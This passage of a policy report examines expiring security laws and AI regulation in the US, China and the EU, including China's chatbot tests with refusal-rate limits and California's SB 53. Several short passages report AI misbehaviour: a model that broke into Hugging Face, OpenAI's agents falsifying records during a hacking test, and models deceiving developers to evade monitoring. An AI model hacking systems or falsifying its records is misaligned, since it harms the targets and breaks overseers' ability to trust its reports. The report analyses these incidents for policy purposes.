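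The checks had identified just over 10 people with possible terrorist ties since they began in late 2015, or one or two a year, and a possible tie does not mean that someone was planning an attack. The case for the program therefore rests mainly on how much harm one attack could do. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk site in 2025.

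All the estimates of the harm done by the lapse come from an agency that wanted its program back, and the lapse makes them harder to check. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*, the agency estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals within four months. It had to estimate because facilities no longer had to report them. No inspector has recorded whether plants have cut back on guards and fences since 2023. The absence of a known attack is weak evidence that they haven't, since such attacks were very rare before the lapse too.

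More than three years later, Congress had not restored the program. In its September 2026 report, GAO recommended that the government give companies ways to have their staff vetted voluntarily. That would help careful companies, but careless ones could skip the vetting.

### The surveillance power that outlived its law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A special court approves the agencies' general procedures once a year, and they do not need a court order for each person. The agencies also collect the messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for these without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows such searches, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence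 law expires in April*.

Congress has always given this power an expiry date:

| Year of decision | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | end of 2012 | created the power |
| 2012 | end of 2017 | none beyond the date |
| 2018 | end of 2023 | required a court order before the FBI could read the results of some searches in criminal cases |
| 2024 | April 2026 | wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches into law; widened the range of companies that must help |
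| April 2026, twice | April 30, then June 12 | none beyond the date |

Congress also passed short extensions before the 2018 and 2024 renewals. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie, but the renewal lasted only two years, so supporters of a warrant requirement soon had another chance to pass one.

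In April 2026, the House rejected two extensions of Section 702, one for 18 months without changes and one for five years with some changes (Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities* (2026)). Two short extensions followed. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a political ally and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed (Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026)). In early June, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11 (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)), and Section 702 expired the next day.

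The surveillance continued after the power to conduct it expired. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, existing court orders remain valid until they expire, as do companies' duty to comply and their protection from lawsuits. The court had approved a year of surveillance in March, so agencies can continue for another nine months, until March 17, 2027. The chemical security standards, by contrast, stopped binding anyone on the day they expired. Drafters can choose either outcome for any law, and a transition period in a safety rule would protect the public while legislators argued.

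If Congress still has not acted by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, which requires showing probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so covering them all would take about 960 applications a day. In practice, the government would have to drop most of them or find another legal basis. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure explains why officials want the power back, but it does not show how much of the information agencies could get by other means.

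Both sides have used the deadline to apply pressure. Supporters of renewal warned that surveillance would "go dark" in June. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* called this a myth meant to get the law renewed without reform. Guariglia, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the power lapse. In November, some senior members of both parties wanted to renew the law in the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), thinks the new Democratic majority would probably reform the law.

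### A lapse in legal protection

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about hacking threats with less fear of lawsuits. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in a stopgap funding law. Companies could still share much of this information during the gap, but at greater legal risk. The lapse therefore discouraged a voluntary safety measure rather than ending a legal duty.

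A long-term renewal was still stalled in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee, insisted that it include a provision on free speech. He has now held up the renewal of two security laws, and both times the expiry date gave him influence he would not have had over a permanent law.

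### Do expiry dates improve laws?

Gersen (2007), a legal scholar, makes the best-known case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation*. Lawmakers know little about a new risk, and a temporary law lets them act immediately and decide again when they know more. It may also be easier to pass, because opponents concede less. Gersen thinks temporary laws make the most sense for newly recognized risks. The argument depends on someone collecting the missing evidence before the law expires and on lawmakers using it.

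The evidence from the surveillance renewals is mixed. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the fall came in 2023, when a deadline was approaching but Congress had not yet changed the law. The FBI may have tightened its rules partly to win renewal, though it was also responding to criticism from the court. CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show.

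The deadline was less effective at getting the government to release information. In April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden let an extension pass after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to request the release of a secret court decision from March (The Washington Times (2026)). They asked the government to publish the decision within 15 days, but it had not done so by early December.

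American states have tested expiry dates on a larger scale. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that abolished state agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them after a review, and 35 other states had similar laws by 1981. *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (Kearney, 1990) found that a dozen states had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of time and money, and legislators seldom closed an important agency. Texas has had more success, abolishing about 40 agencies since 1977 and merging about 50 others, by its review commission's own count. Unlike most temporary laws, the Texas system provides permanent staff to study each agency before legislators vote.

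Even a careful review may change little if an organized group wants renewal. Many of the state agencies license occupations, and workers who already hold licenses benefit from keeping competitors out. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. That is very few if the reviews were meant to remove unnecessary rules, though they counted outcomes and so could not tell how many of the surviving licenses protect the public.

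Repeated deadlines can also force a group to keep lobbying for something it already has. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. *The Sun Also Rises* (Kysar 2006) argues that expiring tax breaks let politicians repeatedly extract campaign contributions from the companies that benefit. The Texas legislature ended its 2017 session without voting to renew the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held back the renewal to gain support for unrelated bills, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

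Bulk Transporter, a trade publication, reported that two of the chemical industry's main associations wanted the standards renewed rather than left to expire in 2023, and that, according to the government, sites had increased their security measures by almost 60% under them. One senator was still able to end a rule that the industry supported and the House had voted almost unanimously to renew, so an industry that disliked its safety rules would find it much easier to get rid of them.

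Renewal often becomes routine. Congress extended Section 702 surveillance in 2012 without changing anything else. In September 2026, it used a stopgap funding law to extend EPA's power to charge fees for chemical reviews (Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). But despite repeated renewals, the chemical standards lapsed in their 17th year and Section 702 in its 18th.

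A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a law runs for terms of *T* years and lawmakers renew it with probability *r* at each deadline. On average, it lasts

*T*/(1 − *r*) years.

A law with three-year terms and a 90% chance of renewal each time lasts 30 years on average and has a 59% chance of surviving its first five deadlines. With the same chance of renewal, ten-year terms would raise the average to 100 years but give lawmakers far fewer occasions to correct mistakes. If renewal is certain, the law never lapses, but the deadline puts no pressure on anyone. Any deadline strong enough to make lawmakers negotiate over a safety rule also carries some risk that the rule will lapse by accident.

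Sometimes the loss is intentional. A 2025 executive order told US agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations, which can be extended by up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set December 5, 2026, as the expiry date for various rules and later withdrew part of that decision. In November, it sent the White House a new version. Chemical Facility Security News suspects this version will extend some of the dates (*FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). Officials who want to keep a regulation must now spend time justifying it, even if nobody has complained.

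### A three-year ban on state AI laws

Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, propose expiry dates for safety duties and for a limit on who may regulate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft for comment in June before introducing it in the House. It would forbid states to make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, a kind of federal override that lawyers call preemption. States could still regulate how people deploy and use the models.

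The ban would end three years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the safety laws would be replaced by federal rules, which state attorneys general could enforce. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that supports AI regulation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

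The new federal duties on developers would expire on the same day as the ban. They include publishing a safety framework and hiring outside auditors twice a year. If Congress did nothing, these duties would end and the states could regulate development again. The results would be different if only one part expired:

| What expires after three years | If Congress does nothing | Who gains from inaction |
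|---|---|---|
| The ban and the federal duties (the draft) | states regain their power; federal duties end | states that want to enforce their own laws |
| Only the federal duties | neither level of government specifically regulates development | developers |
| Only the ban | federal duties continue and states can add more | supporters of stricter rules |

The draft gives both sides a reason to negotiate. If the law expired, developers who want a single national standard would lose it, and people who value the audits would lose them. States with safety laws would gain most, because their laws would still be on the books and they could probably start enforcing them again without another vote. Legislators in other states would have to write new laws.

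Expiry would also benefit developers in some ways. They would no longer face federal penalties of up to $1 million a day or any federal duty without a state equivalent. The state laws would be at least three years old, since no state could have updated its rules on development in the meantime. A developer that considered those laws mild might prefer expiry to renewal.

The draft's whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it would also weaken once the federal duties expired, because it covers employees who report violations of federal AI law. A company could then abandon its safety framework without violating those duties, and an employee who reported this might have no protection under the bill.

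Three years may be too short to learn much. The first audits would be due within a year, then every six months, which allows about four rounds before the deadline. The government would first have to write rules for the auditors and license them, and any delay would leave time for fewer rounds. The draft does require annual reports to Congress, beginning in January 2028, on safety incidents and gaps in the government's powers. But as with the chemical standards, if the AI duties lapsed, much of the information needed to judge them would stop arriving. The draft would also extend the cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, so its sponsors do not think every security law needs a deadline every few years.

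Congress might not let the ban expire. In 1998, it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. AI developers would have three years to seek the same result. Congress could also renew the ban without the federal duties, perhaps in a large defense or funding bill that few members want to block. A clause requiring Congress to renew the two together could not prevent this, because a later Congress could change the clause. But if supporters of renewal cannot agree or find enough votes, the ban would expire under the draft and the states would regain their power.

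## AI rules in China and the European Union: checks before release

China and the European Union already have laws that require checks before some AI systems reach the public, while the federal duties in Obernolte and Trahan's bill are still a proposal. In China, officials test a chatbot themselves and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems will check their own products, and lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

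### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require any model that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and be registered before release (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). In practice, this covers almost every chatbot and image generator offered to the public.

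The published rules leave out most of the procedure. A pseudonymous researcher, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed it from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This is mostly a formality.
2. It tests its own model and submits a safety report, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
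3. It gives provincial officials accounts so that they, or contractors working for the regulator, can test the model before launch.
4. If the officials object to the model's answers, the company retrains it and they test it again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the service.

Some of the lawyers contradicted one another, for example on whether provincial offices run tests or just forward documents, and the process kept changing.

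Scholars disagree about whether China's filing process is a license. Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan says officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model, which makes the filing a license in practice. The repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. Companies never formally fail, because they can adjust their models and try again, and the government publishes only successful filings. Outsiders therefore cannot count the models the process has kept offline, or tell how many of them were harmless.

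### What the tests measure

Companies prepare for the officials' tests with a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. The company writes its own banks of test questions and then samples from them:

| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
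|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers do |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses no more than 5% |

The company also has to check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 96% of a 4,000-item sample of the final data must pass a manual check. The company must update its question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 keywords every week. It must repeat the safety assessment after an important change to the model.

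A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to measure the error rate well. A model that gives a prohibited answer 8% of the time would pass about 99% of such checks, while one that does so 12% of the time would pass only about 3%. But the 90% pass mark allows one bad answer in ten. That would be far too lax for instructions on making a weapon, though it may be tolerable for offensive remarks, because the mark applies to the model's raw output and the company's filters can catch some of the bad answers.

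The limit on refusals is unusual because it restricts false positives directly. US drug law, for example, sets no maximum share of effective drugs that the FDA may turn down. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and beliefs, among other topics, so a model that avoids all of these should fail. However, a company that writes its own questions can choose easy ones. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on 2,303 questions and found that high compliance depended on refusing ambiguous or borderline ones. Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports on research in which Chinese models were more likely than foreign ones to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. The Chinese government intends many of those refusals, so it would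 not agree with the researchers on which ones to count as errors.

The tests mainly cover content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", which range from subverting the state to terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others, which include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information. The list does not include loss of control, and it does not mention hacking or biological weapons. An earlier technical document had instructed developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. According to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the draft of the national standard dropped that passage. The draft also did not require deliberate attempts to trick a model into giving a prohibited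 answer.

A model as skilled at hacking as the one that attacked Hugging Face could therefore pass these tests if it handled sensitive topics correctly. Like any check before release, the filing would also come too late to prevent an attack during internal testing.

Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to such dangers, though slowly. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a think tank with links to the state ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the current rules do not cover AI agents. But *Boiling the Frog* (2026) notes that China's standards body is preparing a mandatory security standard for agents, and the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes limits on agents' autonomy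 and ways for people to intervene. The CAC already has access to models before launch and can hold them back, so it could add tests for these dangers without a new licensing system.

### Waiting times and workarounds

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The total was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025), and it reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Another 955 applications that run on a model with a completed filing had gone through a lighter local registration, so the CAC doesn't have to examine the same model again for every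 product built on it.

The growing totals suggest that China has avoided a backlog like EPA's, but the CAC does not publish the number of pending filings. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two, partly by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Officials have an interest in reporting a short wait, and an average for completed filings leaves out companies that are still trying to complete one.

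Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. The Chinese version completed its filing on July 15, 2026, along with six other phone-based services (Merits & Tree law firm, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). In October, Apple's chairman, Tim Cook, said that a test version was due that month (The News International, *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China*, 2026). The filing may not explain the whole 21-month delay, since Apple also needed local partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026). Still, Chinese customers went without features that people elsewhere had been using safely, the kind of loss that *D* represents in the earlier formula.

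Preparing for the tests can take more work than the standard suggests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, says that provincial officials often demand higher scores than the standard requires, and advises companies to aim for a 97% refusal rate. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it gains if companies overprepare. There are also agencies that specialize in getting chatbots through the process, according to Woo in The Wall Street Journal.

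Companies can also avoid the full check by launching abroad first while they wait, or by selling to businesses, which faces lower hurdles. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker who says that companies can hide noncompliant training data from the regulator. Some companies launch without filing. In a campaign that began in April 2026, whose targets included missing filings, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in about three months. That is over six times the number of services and applications that had completed either procedure by October, although many of the 14,000 had other faults, such as unlabeled AI content. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that the CAC is most likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or produces illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before they list a product. Enforcement against small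 services therefore still depends partly on someone noticing a problem.

### Europe's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed rules for others it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, grades exams, assesses borrowers or helps the police, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

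In most cases, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It signs a declaration, puts the EU's CE mark on the system and registers it in a public or restricted database. No official has to approve the system. An outside body must take part mainly when the AI is in a product that already needs outside certification, or when a provider of biometric identification has not followed the EU's technical standards.

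The outside body's certificate expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a new assessment to extend it. A provider's own declaration has no expiry date, and the provider must repeat its assessment only if it substantially modifies the system. A hiring tool that its maker certified itself could therefore stay on sale for decades without another assessment, though the maker must monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents.

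### How much risk reduction is enough?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act (2021) required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this is unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution and has no way of knowing when to stop.

They base their prediction on medical devices, where EU law already used the phrase. Under that law, the phrase does not require makers to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks, but the AI draft omitted this explanation. In 2010, the Commission objected to a device standard that let makers consider cost. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep cost calculations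 in a separate document, so makers could go on weighing cost against safety without officials seeing it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, as in negligence law, which means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and its effect on how useful the activity is. Limiting cars to 5 kilometers per hour would save lives, for example, but almost nobody would consider it reasonable. This standard can also be stricter than requiring providers to do everything possible to make a system safe, because a system that meets that requirement may still be too dangerous for the benefit it offers.

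The most serious objection is that an AI provider would judge its own precautions before the sale, and it saves money by resolving doubts in its own favor, whereas a judge in a negligence case has no stake in the result. The European Parliament had also called for the "utmost precaution" with automated decisions in justice and policing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that providers will consider costs under either wording, so they should do it openly, with detailed guidance from regulators and advice from the people affected. But openness helps only if someone outside the company examines the reasoning, and when providers assess themselves, that may not happen until something has gone wrong.

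The final act is a compromise. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", but only risks they can reasonably address through the system's design or by giving users information. It does not explicitly let them skip further precautions that would cost too much.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are from 2021 and concern the Commission's draft. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues considered a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, made by a company that did not yet meet any of the requirements. Meeting them all would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A company that also had to create a quality management system from scratch would pay another €193,000 to €330,000, which it could spread over all its products.

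Mueller, of the Center for Data Innovation, estimated in the same year that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center is a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied that Mueller had applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If 10% of systems are high-risk and each costs the full 17% more, the average increase across all AI systems is 1.7%. They added that many companies already do some of what the act requires.

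Their correction is convincing for the total, but a small company whose only product is high-risk would still face the full cost. At the upper estimate, creating the quality system would cost it almost twice as much as developing the product. None of these figures includes the cost of the later rules for general-purpose models, and nobody can check them against real spending until the duties for high-risk systems apply.

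### The most capable models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

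A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, explains how to do all this in more detail than the act does. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, and a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These risks have almost no overlap with the 31 in China's standard.

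A signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may release a model only if it concludes that the risk is below that level. It sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a model report, normally by the day of release. The signatory must therefore justify the release on safety grounds, but it does not need a license. Officials can object only afterwards, when the Commission can order the signatory to withdraw the model or fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

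The code combines scheduled duties with duties that follow an event:

| Duty | By the calendar | After an event |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the company's safety framework | "every 12 months" after a model's release | sooner, if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it |
| Update the model report | "at least every six months" for the company's most capable models | when something undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, such as a new capability or a serious incident |
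| Run lighter evaluations during development | at intervals, if the company chooses them | at chosen amounts of computation or stages of development |
| Report a serious incident | none | within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the company's earlier reasoning, it must update the report before releasing the change. With a six-monthly review alone, the company could release such a change months before updating the report.

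A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behavior and access to tools have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception avoids pointless paperwork, but it also removes the scheduled check in some cases where it would be most useful. For example, users may find a new way around an unchanged model's safeguards. The company must then update its report only if it learns of the problem and recognizes that it matters, so the duty again depends on a danger signal.

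### Review dates and a postponed start

As adopted in 2024, the act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must evaluate how well the system of supervision works by August 2028 and report on the whole act by August 2029, then repeat both every four years. If the Commission misses a date or proposes no changes, the act stays in force unchanged.

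The EU's AI Act puts a time limit on the Commission's power to adjust some of the law's details itself, including the computing threshold for systemic risk. The power lasts five years, then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. US surveillance law, by contrast, expires unless Congress renews it.

Lawmakers made the largest change so far without waiting for any of the major reviews. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

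The main reason was that the technical standards were late. Without them, providers would have had to guess what the act's general requirements meant in practice and might have spent heavily on the wrong measures. The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The amendment uses fixed dates instead, so slow work on the standards cannot change the deadline without another vote.

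A postponed rule still has some effect, because companies designing products today know what it will require, and many would rather build in record-keeping and human oversight from the start than add them later. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty system before December 2027 can rely only on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, since competitors that counted on a postponement avoided the expense. After one last-minute delay, more companies may put off preparing in the hope of another.

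High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems released during the 16-month delay may therefore never need an assessment. The US chemicals law of 1976 treated older substances similarly. The delay also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make a system safer. Instead of exempting older systems, lawmakers could have given them a later compliance date, as the act does for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless of age.

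## US frontier AI laws and bills: audits, emergency orders and compute limits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules for the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but let them release a model without anyone's permission. Members of Congress and California legislators have since proposed outside inspectors, emergency orders and limits on the computing power companies use to build better models.

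Most of these laws and bills impose some duties from the start but reserve their strongest powers for a danger that someone has found:

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Applies without a trigger | Needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | vetoed in 2024 | safety plan and shutdown ability before training; yearly audits | the largest fines |
| SB 53 (California) | in force since January 2026 | published safety framework; regular risk summaries | incident reports |
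| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | passed; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | published safety frameworks | incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | introduced in 2026 | yearly audits; continuing assessment of the largest developers | orders to stop |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (federal) | introduced in 2025 | federal testing before release | none |
| AB 1 (California) | introduced December 7 | evaluators stationed inside companies | incident reports |
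| SB 27 (California) | introduced December 7 | monthly reports on computing power | some or all of the limits on research |
| SB 11 (California) | introduced December 7 | temporary pause on self-improving AI | none |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down promptly. The bill would also have banned the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

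The California Legislature's bill would have had developers judge that risk themselves, with an outside auditor checking their compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report every safety incident. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to look into any customer who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

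These duties did not depend on a trigger, but a court could impose the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that wrote a poor safety plan but had no accident would have risked much less.

When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he also objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the later laws and bills, because they also use computing power to decide which models they cover.

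Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It has no ban on unreasonably risky releases and requires no audits. As the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains, its main duties began on January 1, 2026. They include the following:

- A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.
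- If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and intended uses by the time it releases the model.
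- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Much of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is given in a California State Assembly committee analysis. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It might do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A model that slightly worsens the financial advice ten million people receive would not meet this definition, however large the total loss.

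SB 53 makes each company's promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework as long as it explains why. The law therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its insider-security rule in 2025.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed with SB 315.

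In the fall of 2026, the lawmakers behind the three laws asked AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, and to let outsiders verify the slowdown (Senator Scott Wiener, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*). None of the three laws can require this.

### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face break-in revealed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of their hacking ability rather than their honesty, so lawyers could argue either way whether this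 requirement applied.

Outsiders still know little about the incidents companies have reported. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California will start publishing anonymized yearly summaries only in 2027. Until then, the public cannot compare official reports with incidents that came to light in other ways. Because the summaries will be anonymized, they may not show which companies report too little.

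Because companies write their own disclosures, a company that looks for problems and reports them can appear worse than one that doesn't look. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. He considers it a high priority to give more independent evaluators access. California's existing laws do little to provide that access. SB 813 creates state-approved auditors, but developers don't have to hire them, and the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approval. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 but won't require anyone to use them.

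On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend next steps on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and shutdown powers. His office announced the results on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Two years after he rejected mandatory audits in SB 1047, his administration was planning for mandatory standards and oversight.

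Experience with SB 53 is some evidence for the process rules that Casper and colleagues favor. The law imposed little cost and did not prevent the year's most serious incident, but legislators learned from it which information was missing. This evidence is weaker than it might seem, because much of what the public knows about the break-in came from OpenAI's announcement and METR's investigation, and SB 53 did not clearly require either.

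### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925, would put similar duties into federal law and add outside verification and emergency orders. Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* divides developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
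| Large | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years | hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

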